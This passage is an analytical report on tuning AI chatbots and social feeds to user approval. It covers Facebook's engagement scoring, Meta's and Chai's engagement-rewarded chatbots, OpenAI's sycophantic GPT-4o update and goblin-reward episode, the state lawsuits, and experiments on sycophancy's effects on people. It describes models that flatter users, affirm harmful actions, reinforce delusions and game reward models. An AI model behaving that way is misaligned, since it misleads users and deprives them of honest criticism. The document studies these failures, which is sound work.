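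Platforms still rank feeds mainly by engagement. Engagement is easy to measure, as Epstein told Stanford University (2026), whereas survey answers are scarce and so harder to predict. Platforms that sell advertising also have a reason to reject any signal that reduces the time people spend on them.

Piccardi and colleagues found that pushing down hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on engagement, which is somewhat reassuring. The rate of likes was still 16% lower than in the comparison group, and the rate of reposts was 38% lower. With so few participants, these differences may be due to chance, but a company would want a much larger test before risking such a drop in engagement.

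Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month comparison of a chronological feed, a feed that imitated the engagement rankings on large platforms, and a third feed that the researchers designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The third feed ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. It reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. Because the third feed combined several changes, the comparison does not show which of them helped.

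Another proposal, often called bridging, is to rank posts by approval across opposed groups. Suppose 80% of a platform's users belong to one political side. One post is liked by 90% of that side and 10% of the other, so 74% of all users approve of it. Another is liked by 60% of each side. Ranking by total approval puts the first post on top, but ranking by approval from whichever side likes the post less puts the second on top, by 60% to 10%.

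This rule would address the main drawback of ranking by stated preference, because a post could not score well by pleasing only the reader's own side. None of the experiments described here ranked a feed this way, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on tests of other ways to reduce hostility. The rule could also push down one group's justified complaint because the other group does not want to hear it, while favouring inoffensive posts such as pet videos. Writers and recommenders would adapt to the new signal as they did to the old one, and a test on a few thousand people over a few weeks would miss most of that change.

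## Company records of products tuned to user approval

Some of what companies know about their own rewards and ranking formulas has become public through leaked documents, technical papers and statements they made after something went wrong.

### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that show another reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

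The new formula gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five points, and a significant comment or reshare 30 points. It then multiplied the points by an amount that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017.

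A comment earned its points whether the writer was pleased or angry. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the success of one of its own posts, a list mocking white people that drew 16,000 comments. Many came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all 16,000 comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before the multipliers.

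Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, although time on the site declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Its researchers later wrote that misinformation and toxic content were especially common among reshares. They also reported a Polish political party's estimate that the algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Field experiments on a few thousand users do not detect such changes in what people post.

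Facebook's ranking formula promoted posts that were likely to collect comments and shares as they passed from user to user. In spring 2020 the company removed this part of the formula for civic and health posts, after tests suggested that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", where MSI was the measure of meaningful interactions. Facebook had presented that measure two years earlier as a way to improve well-being, and was now using it to decide whether to fix the side effects of optimising for it. *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that Facebook eventually cut the value of the angry reaction to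 zero and lost no engagement.

These documents are good evidence of what staff believed and what managers decided, but weaker evidence of how the formula affected politics. The Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

### Chatbots that learn what keeps people talking

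Chai Research runs an app where people chat with fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company turned its users' behaviour into labels. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking afterwards or did not press the button for a new reply. A reward model learned to predict these labels, then picked the highest-scoring of several replies from a language model with 6 billion parameters. The company randomly assigned new users to one of three such reward models, or to none, for 30 days. The table shows the change compared with no reward model.

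| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward for keeping people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in users who came back. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' warning that session length is a poor guide to what people value. Return visits may be a better guide, but people also return to things they wish they could quit. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the replies became more flattering, less accurate or harder to stop reading, so the trial shows only that the method achieved the company's goal.

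Meta ran a more informative trial on its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, or "Love", reaction. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight on this reward, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

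| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Users put hearts on about one reply in 1,000, so a 28% increase raises that to about 1.28. Han and colleagues report a 16% loss of helpfulness, but only differences between helpfulness scores are meaningful, not percentages. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reply that scores 0.25 higher would win about 56% of comparisons, so the loss was noticeable but not drastic.

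The goodbyes arose because users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model also penalized some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

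Because the three versions differed only in one weight, the reward must have caused these changes. Few company records support such a firm conclusion. But Han and colleagues did not test whether the models agreed with users' mistakes, so the trial does not show that rewarding hearts makes models sycophantic.

### When the reward model and the users disagree

A second Meta team trained chatbots to play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. The main reward in training came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. In week-long randomised tests, seven of those eight versions increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much each active user engaged with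 them.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on users' conversations preferred it to the previous version 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations preferred it only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, activity per user fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that scored well with one reward model without appealing more to people. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This check protects the company against a model that only appears engaging, but it would not catch one that people enjoy for bad reasons.

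Nie and colleagues also tried predicting thumbs-up reactions and concluded that this signal was unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, along with thanks and good wishes, a pattern that Nie's team says reproduces the sycophancy problem seen in ChatGPT. Meta kept the thumbs-up predictions only to help choose examples for an earlier stage of training.

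Unwanted habits also came from the training conversations, not just the reward model. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the replies before scoring them, so the reward could not favour emojis. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was imitating earlier turns in those conversations. Correcting a reward may therefore not be enough if the prompts already contain the habit.

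Later versions also broke their characters' instructions less often and lectured users less, so tuning for engagement did not make everything else worse. But on a difficult mathematics test, the last version before launch scored 50.5%, while the Llama model it started from scored 68.0%. The team tracked tone, refusals and formatting through all 15 versions but reported no measure of sycophancy.

### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

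OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

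In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May describes several changes made in one update. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

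In a hypothetical example, the primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. This moderate shift in the weights reverses which reply training favors, so harder training then produces more flattery.

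The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch, and a small A/B test, which gave the new version to randomly chosen users, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI, no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

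The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These were partly the same kind of signal that had just been added to the model's training. Since people often like flattering answers, a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well.

### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees said that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate updates on users, and that users preferred the responses from one, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

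If managers chose the finished model with the most return visits, user approval influenced the product twice, first as a reward during training and then through that choice. The choice works like best-of-$N$ selection, applied to whole models instead of single responses. Removing the thumbs reward would still have left user approval influencing which model was chosen.

The employees also describe a clearer warning than OpenAI does. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH praised users too readily and did too much to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement about its hands-on testing, unless the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The newspaper reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That explanation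 is simpler than the published one, which also mentions memory and newer data.

The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, according to the newspaper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which may still be true compared with HH. Restoring an earlier version would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

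The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that developed over weeks or months, and GG and other versions also merit scrutiny. The cases cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because reporters looked for cases and had no comparison group.

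Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, disputes the suspicion of some people in the industry that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He thinks OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then optimised too hard for it. He adds that the people who train models' behaviour at leading laboratories are not thinking about user retention. The employees' account can also be true, since trainers may ignore retention while product managers use it to choose among their models.

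### The missing comparison

OpenAI has explained what it changed, but its explanation doesn't include the reward weights or the results of an ablation (retraining the model with one component removed). It calls the explanation an "early assessment" and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Without an ablation, nobody outside the company can tell whether the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have caused the problem alone or whether the other changes were also necessary.

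To find out, the company could train one version without the thumbs reward, one without the memory changes and one without the newer data, then test them all and HH on the same false claims. If only the version without the thumbs reward corrected more claims than HH, that reward would be the main cause. If every version did, the combination would be the cause. Training another version that differed from GG only in the thumbs reward would show whether that reward was enough to cause the problem by itself. Han and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for hearts, so the evidence that hearts caused unnecessary goodbyes is stronger than the evidence that thumbs ratings caused GPT-4o's flattery.

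### Launch checks and later models

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It did not say what test result would stop a launch, so the promise is hard for outsiders to check.

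In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on daily return visits, so this measure alone cannot distinguish a useful model from a flattering one.

The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was cold. Four employees said that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff the safer version was not connecting with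 users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is evidence of commercial pressure, but it does not show that OpenAI made later models more flattering in response. The Innovation Attorney's legal newsletter *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* reports that OpenAI retired several GPT-4o models in February 2026 and gave sycophancy as the reason.

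### A reward that spread goblins

OpenAI has since traced another odd habit to a reward and published more of the evidence. ChatGPT had started using goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, and its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) connects this to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. The reward came from the company's own idea of a playful style, not from users' ratings, but the case shows how far the effect of a narrow reward can spread.

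ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI examined the reward for this personality and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other responses to the same task. The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

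The habit then entered a feedback loop because OpenAI reused some of the model's responses as worked examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a written instruction for its coding version to avoid mentioning them. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data.

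In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement only to the users who rewarded it. Mentions of goblins, by contrast, spread far beyond the setting that rewarded them. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on one can change its answers to another, an effect that the formula for preference training does not capture. A developer therefore cannot assume that rewarding warmth in a "friendly" personality will affect only the people who choose it. An increase in undeserved agreement would also be much harder to notice than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

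OpenAI gave detailed evidence but did not report an ablation, in which a model is trained without the Nerdy reward and otherwise unchanged. It also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so the effects of the two fixes are hard to separate.

### What the lawsuits allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General (2026) accuses them of deceptive marketing and alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature reinforced whatever users told it and drew them into further use. OpenAI had said in 2025 that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In later experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models. This result makes the allegation more plausible but doesn't show what happened to users in Florida.

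The complaint also draws on an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the analysis found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio alone is weak evidence of sycophancy, because people may mostly ask questions to which the right answer is yes.

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI won users' trust by engineering ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. The suits rely on consumer protection laws, and prosecutors described a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue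 AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people go further than those of many competitors.

The states' claim goes beyond what OpenAI or its employees have described. Both say the company adopted signals that favoured flattery and launched despite its testers' doubts, but neither says it set out to make a flattering chatbot. Internal records could help settle the question. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that the subpoena demands records on how the company keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). Even if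 the states obtain the reward weights and the full A/B results, they will still need an ablation to show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward.

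## Experiments on people who use biased systems

Company records show how users' approval changed the products, but they don't cover the effects on users. If using a biased system changes how people judge faces, quarrels or answers, the labels and ratings they give afterwards can carry its bias into the next system. Filtering machine-made labels out of the training data would not stop this feedback loop, because these labels and ratings come from people.

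### How a three-point bias grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this step in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main task, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each face was a blend of a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, so the researchers knew the right answer. They made exactly half of the sets more sad than happy.

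Fifty people first judged 100 sets each. They were right only 63% of the time and called 53% of the sets sad, a bias of 3 percentage points. Most of the bias came from the first quarter of the trials, when they called 57% of the sets sad. The bias then shrank to about 2 points.

The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new sets, half of them sadder, it classified about 65% of them as sad. The same network trained on correct labels was 96% accurate and had a bias of only 1 point, so the bias came from the labels, not the network's design.

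Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exaggerated the bias because the labels were so noisy. To check, they trained it on two more sets of labels. When the labels were correct except for the 3% they had switched to "sad", the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random and 53% of them were "sad", the network called every set of faces sad.

This is the same effect as in the model that called every cook a woman. Suppose a third of the sets are too close to call, and people call 59% of those sad but show no bias on the rest, calling half of them sad. People then call 53% of all sets sad. A network that always picks the likelier label calls every close set sad, which brings its share to 67%.

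In the last stage, fifty new participants judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed, which might be mere deference. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted, from 51% sad in the first 50 sets to 61% in the last 50, most of the way to the network's rate.

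### The same task with human partners

People also pick up habits from one another, so Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied the first group's answers to 100 sets and then judged ten new sets. They called 55% sad, which is not significantly different from the first group's rate. When another fifty people worked with these answers, their own judgments did not shift.

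The network had learned from 5,000 examples and each person from 100, but the network was still more biased than the people in a further experiment that gave both the same data. In two other versions, the researchers misled participants about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched after a disagreement | Own first answers "sad", first 50 sets | Own first answers "sad", last 50 sets |
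|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | No significant change over time | No significant change over time |

When people disagreed with an answer, whether they gave way depended mostly on whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. They switched about twice as often when they believed the network's answers came from an AI rather than a person, and almost three times as often when they believed human answers did. The bias they learned depended on both the supposed source and the answers themselves. In the third row, ordinary human answers with a small bias still shifted people who thought an AI had given them. Part of the effect therefore comes from AI's reputation and could change as that reputation does.

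### Accurate systems and generated pictures

The same kind of learning can improve judgment. In a second task, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They worked with three simple programs, one at a time. One was always correct, one overstated the percentage by 25 points on average, and one made errors as large as the biased program's, but randomly in either direction.

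With the biased program, participants' own estimates were 2 points too high relative to those they made alone. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The randomly wrong program had no significant effect on either measure. People picked up the systematic error but not the random one, much as a model does when it trains on many noisy labels.

The 2 points are only about a twelfth of the program's bias. In a follow-up, fifty people worked with only the biased program for five rounds, and their bias reached 5 points and was still growing. People are unlikely to correct for an influence they don't notice, and participants misjudged how much the programs had affected them. They said the accurate program had affected them more than the biased one, although by Glickman and Sharot's measure the two effects were equal.

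A third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for headshots of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men, although men of all ethnicities hold about 44% of these jobs in the United States. Participants looked at six faces, a man and a woman from each of three ethnic groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, then saw generated pictures in batches of three, each batch for a second and a half, and then did the task again.

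Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing dozens of pictures described as AI-generated financial managers, and 38% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28% to 27%. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 percentage points. Participants may also reasonably have treated the pictures as a hint about the answer, without thinking any differently about financial managers the next day.

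Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that no one knows how long any of these changes last. They say similar changes could happen in hiring and medical diagnosis. Recruiters and doctors might be less susceptible because they have training that online volunteers judging faces lack, and because they sometimes find out how a case ended. But they may also use the same system every day for years.

### What "49% more often" means

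Chatbots have a different bias, toward whatever each user already thinks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio.

The clearest comparison uses 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered, either as professional columnists or in popular Reddit comments. An AI judge sorted each answer by whether it openly affirmed what the user had done or planned, openly declined to, or did neither. Among answers that took a side, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models 87% on average. The models' rate was 48 percentage points higher, which is about 120% more. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats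 the incorrect wording "48 percent more than humans did", while The Decoder correctly puts the models 38 to 55 percentage points above people.

Most answers, however, took no side. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts for every model, from which these averages follow:

| Answers to requests for advice | People | Average of 11 models |
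|---|---|---|
| Openly affirmed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Openly declined to affirm it | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 68% | 72% |

When all answers are counted, the gap in open approval shrinks from 48 points to 13, though the models still approve about twice as often as people do. The difference in criticism is larger, with people openly withholding approval six times as often as the models. On this evidence, chatbots' main failing as advisers is that they hardly ever tell users they are wrong.

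The 49 seems to be an average over three collections of prompts. For the second, Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and included only posts where the verdict was yes. In one example, someone had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases when they had to choose between two verdicts, and in 56% when they could answer freely. But choosing between the two verdicts at random would also have cleared about half of the posters. To separate flattery from poor judgment, one would also need to know how often the models condemned posters whom the forum had cleared.

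The third collection contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models affirmed 47% of the statements on which they took a side, but there were no human answers to compare this with. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, if the human rate counts as zero in the last two collections.

The rate on the harmful statements also varied by model, from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the leading chatbots of late 2026.

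### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. The forum had blamed the poster in all four. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat some participants' actions as reasonable and justified, and the others' as unreasonable and unjustified. In all three experiments, participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

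| Experiment | People | Effect of the agreeing reply on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, where they knew more than the chatbot did. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply significantly changed these two ratings. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. These messages are closer to behaviour than ratings are, although nobody sent them.

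Participants nonetheless preferred the agreeing replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more willing to use the agreeing model again for similar questions. Users have no reason to rate a reply lower for agreeing with them if they mistake the agreement for an impartial judgment. About as many participants described the agreeing chatbot as objective or unbiased without being asked (7%) as described the critical one that way (8%), even though the agreeing chatbot seldom mentioned the other person's point of view.

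The main weakness is that the study compared only an approving reply with a condemning one, without a neutral reply or a group that used no chatbot. A gap of one point could mean that agreement raised people's confidence by a point, that criticism lowered it by a point, or some combination of the two. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

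It is also unclear which group in the live chat ended up closer to the truth. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of quarrel, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, and the critical chatbot had to condemn the user whatever the facts. Some participants who refused to apologise after talking to the agreeing chatbot may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of distorted judgment because the forum had reached a verdict on them. However, they covered only four situations, and the researchers picked all four because GPT-4o disagreed with the forum's verdict.

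### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added both missing comparisons. The team, which includes the researchers behind the warmth experiments as well as Cheng and Lee, assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, mostly unwise things they had done or were considering. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and a second pass deleted any remaining approving language from the neutral one's replies.

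People with the agreeing chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others as before. The gap between how inclined they were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to how closely feeling understood by the chatbot matched feeling understood by people. The researchers did not randomise that feeling, so this explanation is less certain than the effect on satisfaction.

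These effects are small, and the comparison with a neutral chatbot doesn't show whether the agreeing one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The group without a chatbot could have settled this, but it filled in surveys only at the beginning and end, while the researchers tracked satisfaction in the chatbot groups every week.

People with the agreeing chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeing chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. These results suggest that a good part of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured came from the criticism in their other condition. Agreement can still do harm,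 because somebody who is in the wrong and would have changed their mind after honest criticism loses that chance, as they also would with a neutral chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The agreeing chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A reward model fitted to these preference data, which came from people who wrote the prompts themselves, would favour agreement.

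### When flattering advice still moves people

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much broader experiment with a more reassuring result. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten tasks from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, investing and estimating probabilities. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with a version told to be more sycophantic, or had no chat, before making their decision.

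The measure was the distance between people who leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that without a chat, people who lean toward giving little give $2 on average and people who lean toward giving a lot give $5. A chat that changes these averages to $1.50 and $5.50 has pushed both groups further in the direction they already leaned, while one that changes them to $2.50 and $4.50 has brought the groups closer together.

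The ordinary model was sycophantic in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. It still drew the two groups together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 30 tasks, 10 showed convergence at a loose threshold for significance. One showed divergence, which is no more than chance would produce. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the groups would move apart. The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument and drew the groups together less, but it did not push them apart compared with no chat.

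Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by supposing that users expect some flattery and discount it. For example, a chatbot might endorse 95% of users' good plans and 70% of their bad ones. A user who knows these rates and initially thinks their plan is equally likely to be good or bad should be only 58% confident that it is good after an endorsement. A user who starts with the same 50% confidence but believes that the chatbot endorses only 20% of bad plans will be misled into being 83% confident. Consistent with this explanation, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others.

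The chats made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with a right answer, but convergence is not always an improvement. On matters of taste or values, a chatbot that nudged everybody toward the answer it favours would also bring opposite groups together, but it would introduce a different kind of bias. Conlon and Schwardmann studied mostly short, impersonal decisions, and people may discount flattery less readily in a quarrel with their partner.

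Both sets of experiments found that more agreement left people closer to their initial beliefs. They differ on the effect of an ordinary chatbot, which may flatter people and still tell them something they did not know. Research on political views shows a similar pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues as evidence that talking to sycophantic AI makes people's views more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect in those experiments, and that only models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes had one.

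The two teams also got different results on what users want. In the decision tasks, people found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again, though evidence for the last effect is weak. They were comparing it with a model that already flattered, whereas the people who preferred the agreeing chatbot chose it over a neutral one and a challenging one. People may like a moderate amount of agreement and tire of more. If so, training on user ratings would make a blunt model more flattering but would eventually limit the flattery. However, users did not object to the flattery in OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update.

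### From changed users to new training data

People's preference for answers that agree with them is enough to bias a reward model, even if using chatbots doesn't change anyone. The bias reinforces itself only if people who have used a flattering system then reward flattery more than they did before.

There is little sign of that so far. Over the three weeks, people with the agreeing chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. None of their other ratings from the individual conversations rose, including how helpful the conversations were and their mood afterwards. However, they were rating the same chatbot each time, and the researchers did not have them compare an agreeing answer with a critical one before and after the three weeks.

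The evidence is stronger for labels, because people in the face task did start to give more biased answers themselves. Nobody then trained a second network on those answers. That network might have become more biased than the first, or the new labels might have lost their bias once people worked alone again, as the first group's labels did with practice.

An experiment could test the full loop in which chatbots influence raters, whose choices then train new chatbots. Researchers would randomly assign raters to use an agreeing or a neutral chatbot for several weeks, then have both groups judge the same pairs of answers, including some to users who are wrong. They would train one reward model on each group's choices and use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. If the copy trained on choices from the agreeing chatbot's users endorsed more false claims, flattery would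 have passed from one model to the next through people's judgment. If both copies behaved alike, the raters' history with chatbots would matter much less than their original preferences, which would be what needed correcting.
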